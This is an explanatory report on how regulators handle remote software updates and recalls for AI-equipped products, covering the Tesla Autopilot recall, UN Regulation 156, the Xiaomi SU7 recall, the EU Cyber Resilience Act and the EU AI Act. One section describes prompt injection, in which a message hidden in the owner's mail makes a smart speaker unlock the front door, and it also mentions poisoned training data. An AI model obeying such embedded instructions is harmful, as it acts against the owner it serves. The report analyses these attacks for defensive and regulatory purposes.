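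The order can reveal that a driver-assistance system was involved in a crash when no other source has mentioned it. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) matched a fatal crash in New Jersey in July 2025 to a report from Tesla. Local news had said that a Tesla failed to stop but had not mentioned driver assistance. Tesla's report marked the system as "Verified Engaged", meaning the company had confirmed from the car's own data that the system was engaged. However, Tesla redacted three fields in the public version, and Lambert identifies the system only as "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot".

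The crash reports are a poor basis for comparing makers or software versions. NHTSA says some companies have misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, and that it is working with them to correct the data. A crash count also means little without the number of miles driven with the system on, which the order does not require companies to report.

### The Autopilot recall

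Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis the next year. The agency examined 956 crashes and found three patterns among 467 of them, according to InsideEVs. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. In the other 145, the car left a slippery road. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

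When NHTSA closed the analysis, it said Autopilot did enough of the driving to make people confident in it but had weak controls on how they used it. The agency began discussing its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars. The cars were built from October 2012 to December 2023, according to Popular Science's *Tesla's latest Autopilot recall update affects nearly every vehicle in the US*.

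In its filing, Tesla defined the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Under that definition, the fault lay in how Autopilot supervised the driver, so the update could meet the terms of the recall without improving Autopilot's perception, including its ability to recognise a stationary vehicle.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy:

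- an option to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two
- stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

The one-pull option was meant to reduce confusion about what the car was doing. With the older setting, a driver who nudged the wheel could cancel Autosteer while cruise control kept the car at speed, and might then believe the car was still steering itself. With the new setting, the same nudge cancels both, and the car slows enough to alert the driver.

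On 25 April 2024, just over four months after the filing, NHTSA opened a recall query. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine of these crashes the Tesla hit something in its path, six happened on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental cancellation of Autosteer.

These proportions are almost the same as before the recall:

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update installed |
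|---|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle, object or person ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Left a slippery road or lost grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Accidental cancellation of Autosteer | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

If the one-pull option had worked well and most drivers had used it, the last type should have become a smaller share of the total. Twenty crashes are too few to rule out such a drop. The proportions also cannot show whether all three types became rarer, since they would stay the same if each fell by half.

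When NHTSA engineers tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began. The result was preliminary and applies only to that condition, but it matters because some of the recalled cars have no cabin camera.

The agency also found that owners could avoid or undo part of the remedy. In cars that received the update after sale, the one-pull option was off until the driver turned it on in a menu. The driver could turn it off again just as easily, and NHTSA found that they could do this while the car was moving. When a workshop replaces a defective part, it normally removes the old one, so the driver cannot switch back to it.

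Tesla could also change the remedy after the recall, and it did so by altering the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot. The change may have been an improvement, perhaps to reduce false warnings, but the cars no longer had quite the remedy that Tesla first supplied. For a remote recall, a regulator has to know whether the fix was installed and whether it is still in place a year later.

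The query's third subject is the fixes Tesla left out of the recall. The company had sent separate updates to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, when tyres lose contact with a wet road, and high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. NHTSA had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall, and it asked why the recall did not include the fixes. Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety* describes a similar earlier dispute, in which the agency asked why Tesla had released a safety improvement to Autopilot without a recall.

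Tesla can reasonably argue that makers would have an incentive to delay safety improvements if each one counted as admitting a defect. But if makers can choose whether to call an update a recall, they can keep the most revealing fixes out of the public record.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told Fortune (2024) that she doubted better monitoring could solve the underlying problem. Her research suggests that once a car takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do, so a driver can face the road with open eyes while thinking about something else. If she is right, the update could have worked as designed and still prevented only some of the crashes.

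NHTSA appears to have the query open still, as it has published no conclusion on whether the remedy was adequate.

### Installing the update and removing the danger

The recall did succeed in getting the update installed. The percentages below come from the counts in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

| End of quarter | Cars with the remedy | Share of 2,031,220 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
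| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| September 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

Workshop recalls have much lower completion rates. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that US car recalls between 2000 and 2008 had an average completion rate of about 65%. That figure is old, and it covers cars of all makes, including many whose owners the maker could no longer find. Teslas connect to the company automatically, so the gap reflects Tesla's ability to reach its cars as much as its ability to repair them remotely.

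The last few cars still take a long time to reach. At the end of 2024, 37,703 cars did not have the update, and a year later 23,728 still lacked it. Some of these have probably left the road. Tesla reported no cars as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of two million vehicles made over eleven years. Its rear-camera recall in 2026 went much faster, but all of those cars had the same version of the onboard computer.

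A completed update is not the same as a working remedy. Suppose that the danger is spread evenly over the recalled cars, that a share *c* of them get the fix, and that the fix removes a share *e* of the danger in each. The share of the original danger that remains is:

1 − c × e

A remote recall can reach more cars than a workshop recall and still leave more of the danger in place. A workshop repair that reaches 65% of cars and removes 95% of the danger in each leaves 38% of the total danger (1 − 0.65 × 0.95). A remote update that reaches 98.8% of cars but removes only 30% of the danger in each leaves 70%. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA has the data to estimate how much of the danger the Autopilot update removed in each car.

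The completion rate counts a car as remedied even if its driver has never turned on the one-pull option. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many cars had the option on and how many had it off in each week since the recall. It also asked how many miles cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the update. With these figures, the agency could compare crashes per mile, which is much better evidence than a list of crashes.

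Even that comparison would need care. Owners who install updates promptly may also drive differently, and a wet winter could cause more crashes on slippery roads. Tesla's separate hydroplaning update reached the same cars, so it could make the recall look more effective than it was. NHTSA has to separate these effects to judge the recall across a whole fleet, though a jury can decide whether Autopilot contributed to one crash without doing so.

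The problem is simpler when a company runs the cars itself and can keep them off the road. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, issued two more safety recalls in late 2026, and one still had no fix on 30 November, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

### Updates without a recall

Four other investigations of Tesla's driver assistance show what happens when the maker keeps updating its software and no recall has followed.

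| Subject | US cars | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | Complaints of sudden slowing with nothing ahead | Closed in July 2026 |
| Remote parking | About 2.6 million | 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, with no injuries | Closed in April 2026 after updates |
| FSD in poor visibility | 3,203,754 | Nine crashes, one of them fatal | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
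| FSD and traffic law | 2,882,566 | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured | Opened in October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation |

Tesla's remote-parking feature, Actually Smart Summon, lets an owner move the car a short distance with a phone. Most of the crashes involved parked cars, garage doors or gates, often soon after the car started moving. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that Tesla's updates improved how the car detects obstacles and blocked cameras, and how it responds to moving objects such as gates. The updates were also meant to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation on the cameras.

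NHTSA recorded the case as closed with over-the-air updates, but it took no further action because the incidents were rare and minor. Electrek quotes the agency's finding that less than 1% of millions of sessions led to an incident. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the updates worked, because NHTSA might have closed the case without them. Closing it still seems a sensible use of the agency's time. But there is no recall notice or quarterly count, so an owner who buys one of these cars second-hand has no simple way to check whether it has the improved software.

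Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA ended the braking investigation after four years for a similar reason, the low demonstrated hazard. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

The investigation of FSD in poor visibility is more serious and directly concerns remote updates. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. It sent existing cars software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust had impaired the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect such conditions or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

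A fatal crash in these conditions happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report under the crash order on 27 June 2024 and began work on an improvement to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the case in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

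The nine crashes may also be an undercount. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently. If a maker cannot reliably find the crashes its software was involved in, it will also have trouble showing that an update reduced them.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla another set of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked which software versions and hardware could use "direct photon counting", which Tesla had said eliminates the problem of glare. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for a definition of "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal documents. Engineers generally use the word for things a new version does worse than the old one, which would include negative flips. If Tesla has counted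 regressions across versions, NHTSA could see whether an update that helped in glare made the system worse at something else.

The investigation of traffic violations started with cars that had gone through red lights or moved into oncoming lanes while Tesla's Full Self Driving was on. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there. A fix limited to that intersection would stop the complaints from Joppa without improving how the system recognises red lights elsewhere. To test for a general improvement, engineers would need to try the fix at intersections they had not used to develop it.

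### UN Regulation 156

The EU, Britain, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the maker can sell cars of that type. A later update can make the cars differ from the approved design. *UN Regulation No 156*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), was written to address this problem and came into force in January 2021.

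Under the regulation, a carmaker needs a software update management system, a set of procedures for checking, recording and delivering updates. The approval authority, or a testing body acting for it, audits these procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The software company itemis points out that the rules also cover updates that a workshop installs by cable. In Britain, the approval authority is the Vehicle Certification Agency. Its *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089 as the closest matching industry standard.

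The regulation also introduces a software identification number, the RXSWIN. It identifies the software relevant to one particular approval, and the maker must be able to show which software versions belong to it. UL, a testing and certification company, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The number would begin with "RX79", followed by the maker's own identifier for that version of the steering software.

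Suppose a maker wants to change how its lane-keeping system steers through bends. It first identifies the cars that will receive the update and checks that the new software is compatible with their other systems. It then assesses whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If not, the maker records its reasoning and can release the update under the software's existing number. If the change does affect the approval, the maker must apply for an extension or a new approval, and the software gets a new number. An inspector can later read the number from the car and compare it with the approved one.

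The regulation also says that if an installation fails, the car must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state. Before an over-the-air update, the maker must tell the owner what the update is for and what it will change. That notice would have been useful to owners of the Jeeps that lost power in October 2025, although it would not have revealed the fault.

Some details are unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a working paper on the amended regulation. The paper interprets the regulation as requiring a number for every approval that the maker assesses during an update, unless the maker plans no software updates for that system. It also proposes dropping a duty to declare each change of software version. That would save paperwork, but frequent small changes make an AI system hard to follow from outside.

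Regulation 156 places more of the scrutiny before release than the US system does. However, it does not require the authority to test every new AI model, and the maker is the first to decide whether an update affects an approval. A retrained vision model could stay within every approved limit and still fail to recognise some vehicles that the old model recognised. The audit would confirm that the maker had followed its procedure, but the failure would come to light only if it caused crashes.

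### China and the Xiaomi SU7

China has both kinds of control. Makers need government permission to sell a model, and a national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new models since January 2026. Its requirements are similar to those of Regulation 156. In February 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls, also issued a notice tightening the duty to file over-the-air updates with the government.

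The recall authority had already addressed the dispute over quiet fixes in a notice of November 2020. Makers that use an over-the-air update to remove a defect must file a recall plan, and if the update fails to remove the defect or creates a new one, they must recall the cars again. NHTSA is trying to resolve this same problem with its query about Autopilot, but a rule requiring a second recall helps only if somebody can show that the first one failed.

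On 19 September 2025, the same authority announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard-version SU7 electric cars, built between February 2024 and August 2025. When Level 2 highway assistance was on, the cars might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations, which could increase the risk of a collision if the driver did not step in promptly. Xiaomi's remedy was a free over-the-air update. Six months earlier, three people had died when an SU7 crashed on a highway in Anhui province shortly after its assistance system had been driving. The announcement did not connect the recall with that crash.

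The authority described the defect more broadly than Tesla did in the United States. Tesla's filing concerned the controls on the driver, while the Xiaomi announcement included the system's failure to recognise a situation. Adding louder warnings would therefore not be enough, because the cars would also have to get better at recognising situations or at handling the ones they recognised. But the announcement described those situations only as extreme and set no public test for them. Xiaomi can tell from its records how many SU7s have installed the update, but to find out whether it removed the defect, the authority would have to test the old and new software in the same situations and compare the results.

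## How long must a maker keep a device updated, and what happens afterwards?

A maker can repair a device remotely only while it still has staff and servers assigned to the job. For most consumer devices in the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), will set a minimum period for fixing security flaws. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026. Because the Act deals with security flaws, a maker could comply with it and still let an AI feature get worse or switch it off.

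### What the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which are hardware or software products whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. Talking toys, smart glasses, speakers, home robots and fitness trackers qualify. Cars and medical devices, including any watch that its maker sells as a medical device, are exempt because they have their own cybersecurity rules.

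A product also includes its "remote data processing", meaning software that runs elsewhere, that the product needs for one of its functions, and that was designed by the maker or under its responsibility. For the talking bear, this probably includes the server program that receives the child's speech and assembles the model's instructions. It probably doesn't include a general language model rented from a company such as OpenAI, because the Act's recitals exclude cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The rules that cover the bear's microphone may therefore not cover the model that generates its replies.

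The European Commission adopted guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the guidance contains 67 practical examples but is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the law.

Devices that reach the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from all of the Act's requirements except the reporting duty, unless they later undergo a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough for the law to treat the product as new. The date applies to each unit, not to the model. The Act therefore guarantees support for a toy bear that the factory supplies in 2028, but not for an identical one bought in November 2026.

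### Five years, with exceptions

The support period is the time during which the maker must deal with a product's security flaws. The maker sets it based on how long people can be expected to use the product, what users reasonably expect, the nature of the product and any other EU law on its lifetime. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a minimum of five years as the general rule, but the required period is shorter for some products and longer for others.

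A shorter period is lawful only if people are expected to use the product for less than five years, and it must then match the expected time of use. The fact that children outgrow a cheap toy in two years would be a weak argument for a shorter period if families pass the toy on to a younger child or sell it second-hand. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give much narrower examples of short-lived products: an app for tracing contacts during a pandemic, and programs that stop working when a subscription ends.

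Products that people keep for longer should have longer support, but the European Commission says the support period need not match the expected time of use. Makers may also consider other factors, such as the support periods of competing products and of the components they buy. A home robot that lasts ten years could therefore lawfully have less than ten years of support, but its maker must record the reasons and show them to the authorities on request. If makers of one type of product keep choosing periods that are too short, the Commission can set a minimum for that type.

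The support period runs from the date the maker first supplies a unit to the EU market, which may be long before anyone buys it. The Commission's FAQs give the example of 10,000 units supplied in January 2028 with support until January 2033. A family that bought one in January 2031 would get two years of support. Shops may still sell leftover units after support ends, so a family that bought one in February 2033 would get none. The maker must make the month and year in which support ends clear at the time of purchase. Where technically feasible, the device must also notify its owner when support has ended.

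A component can lose support before the device does. If the company that supplies a toy bear's speech software stops maintaining it in the third year, the bear's maker must still deal with any serious flaw, for example by writing its own patch, replacing the software or disabling the function. The Act does not require the component's supplier to keep maintaining it.

### Automatic updates and the right to refuse them

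The maker must turn on automatic security updates by default where they are suitable, as they usually are for consumer products. The owner must be able to postpone an update or opt out through a clear, simple setting. Security updates must be free and come with a message explaining what the owner may need to do.

According to the Commission's FAQs, the maker is not liable under the Act when a user opts out of updates and a flaw stays unpatched, so the responsibility falls on the owner. That is reasonable for an adult who has read the message. It is harder to justify for a talking toy, because a parent may have turned off updates to keep the toy's personality from changing.

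To reduce such conflicts, makers must provide security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible. The FAQs describe a smart home device that fails to check properly whether it is connected to the right server. Correcting that check is enough to fix the flaw, so the maker should send the correction alone. But a document reader may need a new, stricter component that rejects some files the old one accepted. The maker may then combine the fix with the change in function, because it cannot make one without the other.

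A flaw in an AI model will often resemble the document reader example. Retraining a speaker's model to ignore malicious instructions can also change its ordinary answers, and nobody can separate the security fix from those other changes. The maker has more choice when the fix is a filter or a limit on what the model may control. Owners who like the old behaviour have good reason to prefer that kind of fix, and the wording of the Act arguably favours it too.

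Each security update must stay available for ten years after its release or until the support period ends, whichever is later. An update released for the toy in December 2032 would have to remain available until December 2042. In 2025, Google removed old Pixel software, which stopped owners from undoing the battery limits. The duty could complicate a similar removal if the files included security updates.

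### When a flaw leads to a recall

The Act does not require a patch for every flaw. The maker assesses the risk and chooses a remedy, which can be an update, a workaround or advice to disable a feature. The Commission's FAQs give two examples. A smart home hub that strangers could take over remotely probably needs an immediate patch. If an attacker would have to dismantle and solder an office printer to exploit a flaw, documenting the flaw and advising users may be enough.

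If a product does not meet the Act's security requirements during the support period, the maker must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. According to the FAQs, recalls are likely to be rare. The most likely case is a serious hardware flaw that no update can fix, such as a chip that reveals its secret keys. An over-the-air patch does not count as a recall by itself, as is also true under the EU's general product safety rules.

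This duty to correct ends with the support period. If strangers become able to access a robot's camera a month later, the Cyber Resilience Act no longer requires the maker to repair it, though the robot may still be a dangerous product under other laws.

### Reporting an attack

Makers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An example of a severe incident is an attacker putting malicious code into the channel that delivers updates.

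According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours of learning of it. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. For example, a robot maker that learned at 9 a.m. on Monday that burglars were watching homes through its robots' cameras would have to send the warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

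The maker sends the reports through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team and, in most cases, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the platform opened on 11 September 2026 and that the duty covers products already on the market. The duty therefore covers the bear bought in November 2026, although the bear has no guaranteed support period.

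The time limit for reporting starts when the maker becomes aware of the exploitation, which the Commission takes to mean that an initial assessment has established it with a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform does not record that moment for exploited flaws, so makers need to keep their own evidence of it. The reporting duty does not require makers to search for attacks. A company that collects little telemetry may therefore have less to report than a careful competitor, as with medical device reports in the United States.

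Commentators have disagreed about whether the reporting duty continues after support ends. Under the Commission's guidance, it does. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission added a passage to the final version distinguishing this duty from the duty to handle vulnerabilities, which stops when support ends. The text of the Act supports this reading, because the article on correcting products refers to the support period and the article on reporting does not.

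If support for a toy ends in 2033 and the maker learns in 2035 that criminals are using it to listen to families, the maker must warn the authorities within 24 hours and inform the affected users, but the Act does not require it to write a patch. The warning is still useful, since parents can disconnect the toy. If the maker never offers a fix or a workaround, the 14-day limit for the final report never starts.

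### Which AI faults are security flaws?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". Whether this covers a fault in an AI model depends largely on whether someone else can exploit the fault.

The easiest case is a home robot with an unprotected network connection. If a stranger can use the connection to drive the robot or watch through its camera, the robot has a vulnerability, whatever AI it contains. The maker must deal with the flaw during the support period, and must report it once there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack. If the hijacked robot could injure someone, product safety law also applies to that danger.

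A smart speaker misled by hidden instructions is a less straightforward case. Suppose the speaker reads its owner's messages aloud, and a stranger sends one containing the words "unlock the front door". The model treats those words as a command and unlocks the door. Security engineers call this prompt injection. It requires no software crash or stolen password, because the model is processing text as it normally does.

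This should still count as a vulnerability, because an outsider has exploited a susceptibility in the product to make it act against its owner. Similarly, the security risks described in the EU AI Act's recitals on high-risk systems include attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's behaviour, for example through poisoned training data or adversarial attacks. An ordinary speaker is unlikely to be a high-risk system, but there is no obvious reason to treat the same trick as a security problem in one product and not in the other.

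That reading is a problem for makers, who are not allowed to sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If no language model can resist every hidden instruction, a strict regulator could argue that no speaker with a language model is fit for sale. The definition of "exploitable" gives makers a defence, because it covers only flaws that an adversary could use effectively in practical conditions. A maker that cannot train the weakness out of its model can limit the damage by requiring a spoken code before the speaker unlocks a door, or by preventing the speaker from acting on messages at all.

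The 24-hour deadline does not apply to the toy that explains how to strike a match without anyone having tampered with it. Its output is harmful, but no attacker has exploited anything. The Act's recitals limit it to cybersecurity risks and leave other safety risks to other product laws, so the toy's maker has to look to the rules on toys and general product safety. A broader reading is possible, because the Act takes its definition of a cyber threat from an earlier EU law, where the term includes any potential event that could harm a system's users. At its widest, that would include a child's innocent question, but the recitals make the narrow reading much more convincing.

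| Fault | Vulnerability under the Act? | When the maker must report it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger drives a robot through its network connection | Yes | When there is reliable evidence of a malicious attack |
| Hidden instructions make a speaker unlock a door | Very probably | The same |
| A toy gives bad advice without tampering | Probably not | Never under this Act, though other laws may require a report |

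Good-faith testing does not trigger a mandatory report either. If researchers showed that a hidden message could unlock the door, the maker would have to deal with the flaw, but would have to report it only after learning that somebody had used it maliciously. A consumer group that gets a toy to talk about knives does not trigger a report because it is not a malicious actor, and parents who trick their own toy do not trigger one because they have the owner's permission.

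A toy bear might describe matches because its model is poor, because an intruder edited its instructions on the server, or because somebody planted harmful text in the model's training data. The last two are attacks, but the transcript could be the same in all three cases. A maker that treats every bad answer as a quality problem could miss a break-in, so it should check who last changed the instructions before it rewrites them.

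### Britain and the United States

Since 29 April 2024, under Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, makers of most consumer connected products have had to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. The law does not set the length of that period, so a company can comply by promising one year. Buyers can use the published dates to compare products and hold makers to them, but the rule relies on shoppers caring about the date as much as the price.

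The United States has no general federal rule that requires makers to provide updates for a set time, or to say how long they will. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission created a voluntary label, the US Cyber Trust Mark. Shoppers would scan a code on the label to see, among other things, how long the maker guarantees security updates. UL Solutions, the programme's lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025. Bills introduced in Massachusetts in 2025 would require makers to disclose the support period and warn owners before it ends.

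Voluntary disclosure has worked badly so far. In November 2024, FTC staff published a survey of 184 connected products, including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. For nearly 89% of them, the makers' product pages did not say how long software updates would continue. The staff warned that leaving this out could break federal warranty law if the product comes with a written warranty. They also warned that a maker could be deceiving customers if it advertised how long a product would work and then stopped providing the updates the product needed.

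The survey measured what companies disclosed, not whether updates arrived. A maker may support a device for a decade without having promised to, or go out of business in the second year of a five-year commitment.

### Three products that lost their servers

| Product | Notice | What stopped | What owners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moxie, a robot for children | Announced in December 2024, with no firm date | Conversation, and with it almost everything the robot was for | No general refund, but later a way to run it without the company |
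| Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant | 10 days, to 28 February 2025 | Calls, messages, AI answers and access to stored data | A refund only for recent purchases |
| Nest Learning Thermostat, first and second generations | Six months, to 25 October 2025 | Control by phone, and software updates | A discount on a new thermostat |

Moxie was a $799 robot that held conversations with children, many of whom became attached to it. Its maker, Embodied, ran out of money after an investor withdrew from a funding round. The robot depended on language models that ran on servers, and Embodied could no longer pay for them. Parents had to explain to their children why the robot was going to stop talking.

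Humane sold its AI Pin for $699 plus a monthly subscription. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy much of Humane's technology for $116 million, but the deal did not include keeping the Pins in service. After the service shut down, the Pins could still do a few things offline, such as report their battery level. Only customers whose Pins had shipped on or after 15 November 2024 could get refunds.

Thermostat owners fared much better. Google had supported the first generation, sold from 2011, for about 14 years, and after support ended owners could still set temperatures and schedules on the device. Google also offered Americans $130 off a newer model. Owners mainly lost remote control, which mattered most to people who had bought the thermostat to adjust the heating from elsewhere.

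The Cyber Resilience Act would have changed little in these cases, even if it had applied. The thermostats were supported for far more than five years. Embodied and Humane stopped operating their products within five years of selling many of them, but the Act's support period covers security flaws and does not guarantee a conversation service. When a maker is about to cease operations and will be unable to comply, the Act specifically requires it to inform the authorities and, as far as possible, the users beforehand.

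The thermostat owners could still control their heating because turning it on and off never needed a server. Designers of AI devices can likewise decide which functions must work without a connection. A home robot, for example, could still avoid stairs and return to its charger. Open-ended conversation is harder to preserve on a small device. A basic mode with stored stories and songs would have left Moxie's owners with some use of the robot, but not the companion they had paid for.

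Released code helped some Moxie owners. Embodied sent the robots a final update that let them connect to a different server, and published a program called OpenMoxie that owners could run on a computer at home. Owners also needed an OpenAI account and had to pay to use its language model. The robots kept talking only if someone in the home could set up the program and the robot had received the update before the old servers closed. Parents also became responsible for guardrails that a company had maintained.

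In November 2025, a volunteer developer released replacement software that restored remote control to the old Nest thermostats through another server. Google had not designed the thermostats to allow this, so the developer had to get around their protections. Such work depends on luck and on a flaw that the maker might have fixed.

The Act's recitals encourage but do not require makers to consider releasing source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that agrees to continue handling vulnerabilities. Such a release would come too late for owners whose device maker fails in its second year. Escrow is meant for that situation. The maker deposits its code and documentation with an independent party, which releases them if the maker closes or abandons the product.

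For an AI device, the deposit would have to include more than source code. Because devices check for the maker's signature, a rescuer also needs the signing key or another way to get new software accepted. Handing out the key would expose every device to malicious updates. A safer plan is to deposit a signed final update that lets an owner who physically has the device approve a new server or key. The rescuer would also need the model's instructions and filters, the right to use the model, and money to run it. Embodied's code was useless to its customers until someone else paid for the language model.

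## What does the EU AI Act add, and for which devices?

The EU AI Act requires makers of certain AI systems to monitor them after sale, keep logs, correct faults and report serious incidents. Most of these duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and most consumer devices are not in that class. The duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until August 2028 for AI built into products.

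### The test for AI in products

AI in a product is high-risk under the Act if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the product law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale. Annex III of the Act also lists uses, such as hiring, exam scoring and emotion recognition, that can make AI high-risk in any setting.

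AI can be a safety component because of its purpose or because its failure could be dangerous. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save gas, but it is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that plans heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. The draft counts wrong outputs and drift as failures, as well as breakdowns.

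The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, narrowed the definition of a safety component because lawmakers thought it could make too many systems high-risk. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, user assistance or performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In its draft, published two months earlier, the Commission had interpreted the old definition in much the same way, so the change probably clarifies the law more than it reduces duties. The main definition still mentions property but the new exception does not, so it is unclear how the Act treats a convenience feature that could damage furniture but not hurt people.

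Some product laws let makers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has recognised for this purpose. According to the European Commission, such products still meet the condition about third-party assessment, even if the maker uses this option. The Omnibus lets makers keep the option only if they also follow recognised standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

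### Five devices

| Device | Product law | High-risk? | Where its post-sale AI duties would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot bear | Toy Safety Directive, then Toy Safety Regulation | Arguable, but likely if it has an AI safety filter | AI Act |
| Smart speaker | Radio Equipment Directive | Almost never | No high-risk duties |
| Robot lawnmower | Machinery Regulation | Probably, if AI stops the blades for people | Machinery Regulation, once amended |
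| Health wearable | Medical Device Regulation, if it has a medical purpose | Usually, for the medical feature | AI Act and Medical Device Regulation |
| Car | Vehicle type-approval rules | Yes, for functions such as lane assistance | Vehicle law |

Toy makers can avoid third-party assessment only by following harmonised standards, so on the Commission's reading the bear meets the third-party assessment condition. It is less clear whether the bear's AI is a safety component. In its draft, the Commission says that software that recommends music in a toy is not one. A language model that explains how to strike a match is a closer case because a wrong answer could lead to a burn, though the maker could argue that the danger comes from what the child does next.

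An AI filter that blocks dangerous advice is easier to classify as a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm. The Act defines a system's purpose by the maker's instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a company that advertises an AI child-safety filter will struggle to deny that its toy contains a safety component. A toy bear that infers a child's mood from their voice could also be high-risk under Annex III.

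Smart speakers fall under the Radio Equipment Directive, which lets makers assess the safety of their own products even without harmonised standards. An outside check may still be required for other reasons, such as radio interference, but under the Omnibus such a check does not make a product high-risk. Even a speaker that can unlock the front door would therefore normally not face the high-risk duties, and nor would most smart glasses.

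A lawnmower's camera system performs a safety function if it stops the blades when a child approaches. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside check of safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this phrase covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

If the mower's AI is high-risk, almost none of the AI Act's duties apply to it directly. This is because the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of the Act's list of product laws to Section B, to avoid overlapping rules. The Act still determines which Section B products are high-risk, but the Commission must add matching requirements for machinery to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on logs, monitoring and incident reports. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament had wanted to move all the product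 laws to Section B, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the final text moved only machinery.

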